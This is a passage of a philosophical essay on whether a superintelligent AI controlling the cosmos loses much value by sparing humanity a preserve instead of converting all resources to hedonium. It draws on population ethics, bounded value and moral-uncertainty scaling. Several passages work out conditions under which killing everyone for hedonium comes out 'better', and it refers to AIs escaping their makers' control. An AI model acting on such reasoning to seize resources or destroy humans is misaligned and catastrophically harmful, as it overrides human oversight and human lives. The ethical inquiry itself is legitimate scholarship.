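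The potential gain does not have to be likely. Suppose that good relations with other powers would add 1% to the value of the universe, and that sparing humanity makes them more likely by one in a million. The expected gain is 10⁻⁸, a thousand times a share of 10⁻¹¹. But one can make up an equally small probability that sparing humanity makes good relations less likely. Bostrom never claims that the host wants humans spared, and he warns against focusing exclusively on human welfare. If most of the host's members were AIs that had escaped their makers' control and all shared one goal, they might prefer another AI like themselves.

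There are still reasons to think that sparing humanity is the safer guess. Any power that might one day meet a stronger one would benefit from a norm against destroying the weak. A preserve also keeps options open, which Bostrom recommends when we can't yet ask the host what it thinks. If the builders later learned that the other powers would rather have hedonium in the Milky Way, they could reconsider and would have lost only some of one galaxy's energy. But if they killed everyone and then learned that the other powers would have preferred the preserve, they could make amends only if they had recorded people's minds, and the other powers might not accept the copies as a substitute.

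## Does a very large universe make these theories behave as if value were linear?

On theories that are not separable, how much value a human preserve gives up can depend on what other lives exist, including those in distant civilizations that nobody ever bargains with. Most of the calculations so far assumed a universe containing only humans and hedonium. The real universe also contains every creature that has lived on Earth, and perhaps a vast number of aliens.

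Tarsney and Thomas prove that many theories that do not simply add up the value of lives will rank options as if they did, if the *background population* is large enough. The background population is all the beings whose lives a decision does not affect.

### From averages to sums

Suppose a civilization can create either population X or population Y, and a background population Z exists either way. A theory A *converges* with an additive theory A′ if, once Z is large enough,

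A ranks X + Z above Y + Z whenever A′ ranks X above Y.

How large Z must be can depend on X and Y.

Average utilitarianism is the simplest case. If the background population has |Z| members and average welfare c, adding X raises the average by

Σ(w − c) / (|X| + |Z|),

where w is the welfare of each member of X. When |Z| is enormous, the denominator is almost the same for X and Y, so the better option is the one with the larger sum. Ranking options by that sum is *critical-level utilitarianism*. Each life counts for its welfare minus a critical level, here c, so adding a life below c makes the world worse even if the life is happy. Theories like Ng's, which multiply average welfare by a concave function of population size, converge in the same way.

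Tarsney and Thomas also prove that the theories come to agree about ratios between differences in value. The fractional loss, L, is a ratio of this kind. The background keeps its value whatever the civilization does, so L is now the lost share of what the civilization can add. If full conversion would create N hedonium minds, and the humans are few enough to ignore, average utilitarianism gives

L ≈ s × |Z| / (|Z| + N).

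With no background population, this is zero, and only the humans' slight effect on the average remains. If the background is as large as the hedonium population, L is half the preserve's share of resources. If it is a hundred times as large, L is 99% of that share. A larger background population therefore increases the value an average utilitarian loses to the preserve, but not much beyond the preserve's share of resources.

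The exception is a universe whose other inhabitants are already as happy as hedonium. More hedonium then adds no value and each human life reduces it, so L is undefined because it is a fraction of a gain that is zero.

### How many others are there?

About 10¹¹ humans have ever lived. Tarsney and Thomas assume that at least 10¹¹ wild mammals are alive at any time and that a tenth of them die each year, which means at least 6.6 × 10¹⁷ have died since the extinction of the dinosaurs. Counting all vertebrates over 500 million years gives at least 5 × 10²⁰. Even if each mammal is weighted by its lifespan and the number of neurons in its cortex, so that a mouse counts for less than a person, the mammals still add up to about 10¹³ human equivalents.

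These numbers far exceed the eight billion people alive today, but are negligible beside the 10⁵⁶ blissful minds that a hundred billion galaxies might hold. Only other civilizations could supply a background population that large. The whole universe is at least 154 times as large as the part we can reach, so if civilizations are common, more than 99% of them are probably out of reach. Tarsney and Thomas call this hypothesis entirely speculative, and are much more confident in their count of past animals.

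The smaller count can still change which option is better. In an otherwise empty universe, average utilitarianism favoured protecting the people now alive over killing them to make hedonium. With the same welfare numbers (10 for people who are protected, 3 for people who are killed and 100 for hedonium) and a background average of zero, the theorem's inequality implies that killing them to make hedonium becomes better once the background population exceeds about 5.6 × 10⁸ divided by s.

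| Preserve | Background needed to favour conversion | Is it large enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Policy C | 5.6 × 10¹² | yes, even with past mammals at their lowest weight |
| The Milky Way | 5.6 × 10¹⁹ | yes, if all past vertebrates count fully |
| One star system | 5.6 × 10³⁰ | only with aliens |

Past animals lower average welfare, and adding hedonium reduces their effect on it. But with 5 × 10²⁰ past vertebrates and a preserve the size of the Milky Way, converting the preserve to hedonium raises the average by only about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁵ of a point. An average utilitarian would then have to say that killing everyone is better, but that sparing them would lose almost no value.

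Tarsney and Thomas find a similar pattern when they ask how much the present generation should sacrifice to prevent extinction. They suppose that 10¹⁰ people are alive now, and that 10¹⁷ could follow and would be twice as well off. To cut the risk by one in a billion, an average utilitarian with no background population would give up two billionths of present welfare. With a background population of 10¹³, the sacrifice rises to four millionths, and with 10²⁰ it rises to 2%, about the same as for a critical-level utilitarian.

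### Equality and the worst off

Many egalitarian theories converge with *prioritarianism*, which adds up the value of lives but gives more weight to benefits for the worse off. The proof of this requires the penalty for inequality to vary smoothly with the distribution of welfare.

The theorem gives exact weights for a theory that penalizes the average welfare gap between two beings, with a penalty of strength α. If everyone in the background has a welfare of zero, a life at welfare w counts for w − 2α|w|. With α = ¼, a happy life counts for half its welfare and a miserable one for one and a half times its misery, so misery weighs three times as much as happiness. This extra weight hardly changes how much value is lost by preserving a galaxy for humans. Even if all 10²⁴ people in that galaxy were as miserable as hedonium is happy, they would subtract only 3 × 10⁻²¹ of what 10⁴⁵ hedonium minds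 would have added there.

A sharper priority for the badly off can matter much more. With one human among every 10¹² beings, the steep curve −1/w¹² gave a loss of 6%. Adding a huge background population at a welfare of 50 lowers the loss to 0.02%, but adding one at 90 raises it to 39%. The better off the background is, the less hedonium improves on it, while the humans at 10 still fall far below it. So convergence with an additive theory doesn't guarantee that L is close to s.

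For rank-discounted theories, which give better-off beings less weight than worse-off ones, the result depends on whether the weights approach zero. If they level off above zero, the theory converges with total utilitarianism, provided that nobody in the new population is worse off than the worst-off being in the background. L is then close to the preserve's share of resources.

If the weights shrink towards zero by a constant factor, as in the version that gave losses of 90%, the theory instead converges with *critical-level leximin*, which compares the worst-off beings first, then the second worst off, and so on. On this view, adding anyone whose welfare is below the highest level in the background makes things worse. Tarsney and Thomas prove only that the two theories give the same rankings when the welfare levels of the new populations lie within the range of a sufficiently varied background.

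The loss can then be unlimited. Suppose each place in the ranking carries one billionth less weight than the one before, and eight billion aliens live at a welfare of 50. Adding eight billion humans at a welfare of 10 pushes the aliens and all the hedonium down the ranking, which subtracts about 1,200 times as much value as the hedonium could add. The result is better for people who already exist, because raising them from 3 to 10 takes priority over any benefit to beings who are better off.

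Maximin behaves differently. A past animal or distant alien with a worse life than anyone in the preserve would have the same effect as a malfunctioning hedonium mind. Maximin would then give no reason to prefer either the preserve or conversion.

Brittle holism also falls outside the theorem, because a large fixed penalty for the first flaw is not smooth. The theorems cover only theories based on how many beings live at each level of welfare, so they don't apply to theories about variety or the order of the cosmos.

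### Bounded value in a crowded universe

Moorhouse and MacAskill expect a limit on the value of the whole universe to make little difference to human choices, because a bounded curve is almost straight over a short enough stretch.

Take the curve V = R/(R + K) again, and suppose that the rest of the universe already contains B units of well-used resources, where 1 unit is everything the civilization can use. With an amount x of its own, the civilization adds

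V(B + x) − V(B) = Kx / ((B + K)(B + K + x)).

Full conversion uses x = 1 and a preserve leaves x = 1 − s, so

L = s(B + K) / (B + K + 1 − s).

As B grows, L approaches s. With K = 0.01, policy C loses about 0.0001% of what the civilization can add if the universe is otherwise empty, 0.005% if B is 1, and 0.0099% if B is 100. L never exceeds s, because the value added is still a concave function of x. Diminishing returns had kept the loss from the preserve well below s, and a large background removes that effect. Häggström's objection then applies again, because the last galaxy is worth nearly as much as the first.

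Some bounded curves don't work like this. With V = 1 − e^(−R/K), the background multiplies every gain by the same factor, which cancels out of the fraction. If K = 0.01, policy C loses about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁶ of what the civilization can add, however many aliens there are. Moorhouse and MacAskill's inference requires humanity's contribution to be small on the scale over which the curve bends, and that scale is the same everywhere on an exponential curve. But there is a strong reason to reject this curve. If the universe is otherwise empty, it makes a civilization that turns all its resources into misery about 10⁴³ times as bad as one that does this with a hundredth of them.

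A background population can also weaken the objection from human suffering, which was most serious when goods and bads counted separately and the rest of the universe contained nothing bad. Suppose the value of goods and the disvalue of bads have the same low limit, and other civilizations contain far more of each than ours could add. If their goods outnumber their bads by r to one, one more unit of bads counts about r² times as much as one more unit of goods. When r is 1,000, a human galaxy with 10⁹ units of bads cancels only about a ten-millionth of the value that 10²² good star systems add. When r is three million, it cancels about 90%.

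### Counting only humanity's difference

A bounded theory can exclude the aliens by placing the bound on the value of the difference humanity makes, instead of on the value of the universe. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare humanity's domain to a bubble rising from the ocean floor, judged without regard to the other bubbles. B then disappears from the formula. This brings back the discount for diminishing returns, but it also means that a little human suffering can again ruin an otherwise good future.

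In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) object to caring about one's own difference in this way. They begin with a rescuer who hopes that a landslide is severe, because he could then save six people instead of two. The preference looks self-regarding but does no harm, since he can't choose how severe the landslide is. Their stronger objection concerns choices under uncertainty.

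One option *stochastically dominates* another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of goodness, and a better chance of reaching some level. Greaves and colleagues imagine a coin toss that affects how good the world is:

| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| A | 20 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 20 + x |

If x is positive, B dominates A. Each has a 50% chance of yielding 10, but otherwise A yields 20 and B yields 20 + x. However, A is certain to make a difference of 10, whereas B makes a difference of either 0 or 20 + x. Someone who is averse to risk in the difference she makes will choose A if x is small enough. If she values her difference by its square root, she will choose A for any x below 20. The paper's figure of 2.5 is too low. The coin could represent whether distant aliens are flourishing, so a theory that limits the value of humanity's difference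 can recommend an option that is plainly worse for the universe.

Such preferences also work badly when many people share them. In another case from Greaves and colleagues, two donors each choose a safe project with a small harmful side effect over a risky one. Together, the two risky projects would have saved the same number of lives for certain, without the harm. The same could happen on a cosmic scale if each of a billion civilizations could have either one common-sense utopia for certain or a 1% chance of a thousand. If each civilization places a low limit on the value of the difference it makes, each takes the certain utopia, and the universe contains a billion. If they had all gambled independently, it would almost certainly contain about ten billion.

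Even a single civilization may have to take that gamble if it is uncertain enough about the rest of the universe. In *Exceeding Expectations* (2018), Tarsney shows that enough background uncertainty can make the option with the higher expected value stochastically dominant, so anyone who respects dominance has to rank options almost as a linear theory would. *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise* (2018) independently reaches a similar result. Suppose the civilization's uncertainty about the total elsewhere has a two-sided exponential distribution, in which the probability falls by a factor of e for every thousand utopias above or below the central estimate. The 1% chance of a thousand utopias then makes the universe more likely to reach any given total than the certain option does. Tarsney's result relies on the probability of extreme totals falling no faster than exponentially, and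 nobody knows whether reasonable estimates of alien welfare have that shape.

The dominance objection does not apply to every theory about making a difference. Greaves and colleagues note that someone who maximizes the expected difference she makes avoids it, but she then values that difference linearly. They conclude that a risk-averse concern for making a difference isn't pure benevolence, but leave open whether people might have other good reasons to want to make a difference, such as giving their lives meaning.

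*Better difference-making views*, a forum post by someone quite sympathetic to this kind of risk aversion, adds that the standard version gives special status to a default option, against which it measures the difference an action makes. It is hard to say what the default would be for the preserve. A superintelligence that already controls the Solar System will determine humanity's future whether it acts or waits, so none of its options obviously counts as doing nothing.

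An average utilitarian might try a milder restriction and count everyone in the region we can still affect, which leaves out past animals and unreachable aliens. Tarsney and Thomas reply that this can put agents with the same values in conflict. In their example, an earlier agent adds either a neutral life at welfare 0, which will be over before a later agent chooses, or a miserable life at −1, which the later agent will have to count. The later agent then adds either three people at 5 or one at 6. After the neutral life, she would add the one person at 6, and the average from the earlier agent's point of view would be 3. After the miserable life, she adds the three people at 5, and the average is 3.5. So the earlier agent creates the miserable life to influence her, although both would have preferred the neutral life followed by the three people at 5.

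## How should doubt about the shape of value change the estimated cost?

For a total utilitarian, leaving humanity a preserve the size of the Milky Way loses about 10⁻¹¹ of all achievable value. If value is limited or holistic, the loss is half or more on some theories. Few people can be certain that all these theories are false, and even a little doubt raises the estimated loss enormously.

Suppose someone is 99% confident that value is linear and 1% confident in a *fragile* theory, meaning one on which a small region can ruin much of the value of the whole. If the fragile theory puts the loss at half, the expected loss is

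0.99 × 10⁻¹¹ + 0.01 × 0.5 ≈ 0.005,

or 0.5%. That is 5 × 10⁸ times the preserve's share of resources. The linear theory has 99% of the credence but supplies only about two billionths of the expected loss. For the two theories to contribute equally, confidence in the fragile one would have to fall to about 2 × 10⁻¹¹, and hardly anyone can be that sure of anything in ethics. Under policy C, the same doubt raises the expected loss from 0.01% to 0.51%.

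The 1% credence has to cover factual claims as well as moral theory. For example, the objection from human suffering works only if goods and bads are counted separately, the value of goods has a low limit, and the universe otherwise contains almost nothing bad. If each of these conditions has a 10% chance given the ones before it, the credence is 0.1% and the expected loss is 0.05%, which is still 50 million times the preserve's share.

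### Adding up losses from different theories

The calculation adds half the value of one theory's best universe to a hundred-billionth of the value of another's, which assumes that the two best universes are equally good. Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, show that such an assumption can change which population ranks higher. Population A has four people with an average well-being of 50, and population B has sixteen with an average of 25. B has the higher total, 400 against 200. Someone who gives the total and average views equal credence, and uses these numbers without rescaling them, will conclude that B is better. Multiplying all the average view's numbers by a million doesn't change what that view implies, but it makes A rank higher overall.

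Some philosophers infer that nobody can compare amounts of value across theories. If they are right, the 0.5% figure is meaningless, and people unsure which theory is true need another way to decide. They could act on the theory they find most likely, which would return our 99% utilitarian's estimate to 10⁻¹¹. Greaves and Ord object that a person might have only 10% credence in the theory she finds most likely. She could then choose an option that she is 90% sure is much worse than another.

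Moorhouse and MacAskill compare several ways of putting theories on a common scale. They imagine someone who divides her credence equally between three utilitarian theories.

| Future | Value has no limits | Goods and bads are both limited | Only goods are limited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

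She has to choose between two options. The safe one has a 90% chance of the common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of the best future and a 5% chance of extinction. The ambitious one has a 70% chance of the best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia, which we can treat as the worst feasible future.

On the *extinction–best* scale, the gap between extinction and the best future is the same size on every theory, so she can average the numbers directly. The safe option is worth 0.53 and the ambitious one −333. Nearly all of this difference comes from the −10,000 entry in the table.

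The *pairwise* method compares theories two at a time, using something that both plausibly value alike. The theory without limits and the theory that limits only goods both treat bads as adding up without end, so the worst future should be equally bad on both. This requires multiplying all the first theory's numbers by 10,000. The two theories that limit goods have the same limit, so their best futures stay equal. The ambitious option is now worth about 1,670 and the safe one about 170.

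*Variance* scaling gives every theory the same overall spread of value across possible futures, using probabilities fixed in advance. With this method, Moorhouse and MacAskill find the safe option only slightly better than the other.

### The preserve on each scale

The figure of 0.5% assumes the extinction–best scale. Variance scaling requires probabilities for the possible futures, so suppose that half of them end in extinction. On the fragile theory, nearly all the others are worth half as much as the best. On the linear theory, one in a hundred of the others is close to the best and the rest are worth almost nothing. The standard deviation is then 25% of the best future's value on the fragile theory and about 7% on the linear one. Variance scaling makes the standard deviations equal, so the linear theory's best future is worth about three and a half times as much as the fragile theory's,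 and the expected loss falls to 0.14% of the expected value of full conversion.

The pairwise method has a much larger effect. Suppose a star system full of misery is about equally bad on both theories. On the linear theory, a galaxy of hedonium is worth at least 10¹¹ common-sense utopias, and nearly all of that value is lost with the preserve. On the fragile theory, all the goods in the universe are worth only one or two utopias, so losing half of them loses the value of about one utopia.

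| Scale | What the theories agree on | Expected loss | Part due to the fragile theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction–best | the gap between extinction and the best future | 0.5% | nearly all |
| Variance | the overall spread of value | 0.14% | nearly all |
| Pairwise | how bad a star system of misery is | 10⁻¹¹ | less than a trillionth |

So a critic of the preserve needs a reason to prefer one of the first two scales. Moorhouse and MacAskill reject the extinction–best scale, which ties a theory's influence to the size of the reachable universe. They tentatively conclude that more is at stake in the best future on theories without limits than on theories with them. This would bring the expected loss below 0.5%, but it leaves open whether the loss is closer to 0.14% or to 10⁻¹¹.

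In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) defend variance scaling on the grounds that it gives theories "equal say". They criticize scales that match only the extremes. In their example, Sophie is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism on which the best and worst options are ten billion happy lives and ten billion lives of agony, and 1% confident that lying is always absolutely wrong. If the best and worst options are equally far apart on both theories, a lie is as bad as ten billion lives of agony, and she may not lie to a murderer to save her family. The absolutist theory gets this much weight because it sorts nearly everything into two classes. Brittle holism, which sorts universes into flawless and spoiled, gets too much weight on the extinction–best scale for the same reason.

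Equal say also has a drawback. Shulman and Bostrom point out that applying it to the preferences of different agents might give a thermostat as much weight as a complex mind. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, similarly objects that variance scaling and related ways of weighing theories take too little account of how much is at stake. This seems fair, because if total utilitarianism is true, far more is at stake in the use of a galaxy than if almost all value can fit around one star.

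### Theories that favour the preserve

The expected-loss calculation is biased against the preserve. Because L can never be negative, a theory whose best universe contains a human region adds nothing to the sum, even if destroying humanity would be a disaster according to that theory. A fairer calculation uses the difference in value between keeping the preserve and converting everything, which can be positive or negative.

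Suppose our utilitarian is 98% confident in the linear theory, 1% confident in the fragile one, and 1% confident in a theory on which converting humanity's region would lose half of all value, perhaps because the region belongs to the best pattern or adds variety that nothing else would supply. On the extinction–best scale, the expected loss and gain from the two unlikely theories cancel, so keeping the preserve loses about 10⁻¹¹. If she instead gives 2% to the theory that favours humanity, 1% to the fragile one and 97% to the linear one, keeping the preserve has an expected *gain* of 0.5%.

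Theories that give priority to the worst-off favour protecting the people now alive, but they can also count later generations as a loss. A 1% credence in such a theory therefore shouldn't be treated as a 1% credence that the AI should convert everything.

Other theories oppose conversion because they hold that killing people is a grave wrong, even if the outcome is better. To include them, we have to compare the strength of the reasons for each act, which Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call *choice-worthiness*, and not only the value of outcomes. In Baker's example, a small lie would avoid some social awkwardness. An agent is two-thirds confident in utilitarianism, which scores the lie at 2 and honesty at 1, and one-third confident in Kant's ethics, which scores the lie at −100 and honesty at 10. The expected score is 4 for honesty and −32 for the lie, so she should tell the truth even though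 she thinks lying is probably right.

The same reasoning could protect humanity, but this again depends on the scale. Suppose the common scale equates the value of one happy life on both theories, and that killing one person is as bad, on the theory of rights, as failing to create a trillion happy beings. Killing eight billion people is then as bad as failing to create 8 × 10²¹ happy beings. A galaxy of hedonium could hold 10⁴⁵ such beings. Even someone who was 99% sure of the theory of rights would have to convert the galaxy, because a 1% credence in total utilitarianism gives the conversion an expected value of 10⁴³ happy beings. Greaves and Ord prove a similar result about theories of value: when enough lives are at stake, total utilitarianism or a close relative determines which option ranks best, even if its credence is low. They have some sympathy with readers who take this as a reason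 to reject averaging across theories.

The critic of the preserve therefore can't count the fragile theory while dismissing the theory of rights. A scale that compares theories life by life makes both negligible, the fragile theory because everything it values amounts to one or two utopias. Giving the theories roughly equal stakes makes both count, and most people are far more confident that killing everyone would be wrong than that a distant human region would ruin the universe.

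### Tiny probabilities

Letting a 1% credence determine nearly the whole estimate may look like *Pascal's Mugging*, a thought experiment in which a mugger promises someone an astronomical reward for her wallet. She thinks he is almost certainly lying, but the reward is so large that its expected value is still enormous. Baker observes that a moral theory can play the mugger's role if it implies that the stakes are vast, and calls decisions dominated in this way *fanatical*.

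The preserve calculation differs from the mugging as long as L cannot exceed 1. A mugger can make up for being less believable by promising more, but no fragile theory can imply a loss greater than all the value at stake. The expected loss therefore can't exceed the credence in the fragile theories. At a credence of one in a million, it is at most a millionth of that value, which is 100,000 times the preserve's share but still a loss most people would accept to save humanity. A 1% chance is not a minute probability, since people routinely take precautions against less likely dangers.

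The calculation does become fanatical if bads have no limit. The bads in a human galaxy where 1% of everything is bad can then outweigh all the goods in the universe by a factor of a billion. On the extinction–best scale, a one-in-a-billion credence in this theory makes the expected loss as large as everything the universe could achieve. The pairwise method avoids this. If misery is equally bad on the linear theory and the theory with unlimited bads, a 1% credence in the latter adds only about a ten-thousandth to the expected loss.

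But the pairwise method can lead to another kind of fanaticism. On a theory where value rises steeply enough with the size of a mind, nearly any preserve loses nearly all value. Suppose that theory and the linear one agree about the value of one human mind. The best giant mind is then worth so much more than any number of smaller ones that even a tiny credence in the theory makes the expected loss close to 100%.

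MacAskill and Assadi describe the general problem in Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*. Someone who takes seriously a theory on which the best use of resources is a thousand times better than ordinary uses should also consider theories that put the ratio at a hundred thousand or ten billion. It seems irrational to be a hundred times less confident at each step, so the expected value of the best use grows without end. They conclude that some methods, including variance scaling, may give too much weight to theories with extreme upsides, and that nobody should be confident in any particular method.

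Baker doubts that limiting value would solve the problem. A person can favour a theory that limits value, but if she is morally uncertain, she cannot rule out every theory that has no limit. We may have to ignore theories in which our credence is very small. A cut-off of one in a million would exclude the most exotic theories of giant minds, for anyone who finds them that unlikely, but would still count a fragile theory held with 1% credence.

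### Compromise as a hedge

Shulman and Bostrom, who recommend policy C partly as a hedge against moral error, acknowledge that the case for it depends on how one handles uncertainty. One method may recommend spending everything on super-beneficiaries even if that is unlikely to be the best use of resources, while another may recommend setting some aside for existing humans even if it would probably be better not to. Shulman and Bostrom find the second result more plausible. They compare setting resources aside for humans to the protection that societies already give to minorities with expensive needs, in which they include the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British Royal Family.

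Protecting humanity is a worthwhile hedge if the expected loss it prevents is larger than the share of value it gives up. If that share is 10⁻¹¹, almost any doubt about conversion is enough to justify it. If the share is 0.5% on the extinction–best scale, the theories that favour humanity need more credence. For example, if destroying humanity would be as bad on those theories as losing half of all value, they need a combined credence above 1%. Someone who gives them 20% gains 10% in expectation, twenty times the share given up. So the hedge is still easily justified for most people, though the share it gives up is no longer negligible.

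The argument that protecting humanity sacrifices little value fails for a utilitarian who has 1% credence in a fragile theory and none in any theory that favours humanity. Her only reasons to protect humanity are the practical reasons for compromise. For the preserve to be worthwhile, it has to raise the chance that the rest of the universe will go well by about half a percentage point, rather than by one in a hundred billion. A bargain that prevented a war over the Solar System could easily do so. If the AI is already in full control and has no rivals to bargain with, the improvement might well be smaller.

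She can also reduce the expected loss by choosing a smaller preserve. If a single star system that is 1% bad loses only 1% of all value on the fragile theory, a 1% credence in that theory makes the expected loss about 0.01%. Under maximin, the preserve's size makes no difference, but how well its inhabitants are cared for does. A small preserve in which nobody has a terrible life therefore hedges against both kinds of theory with the least expected loss.
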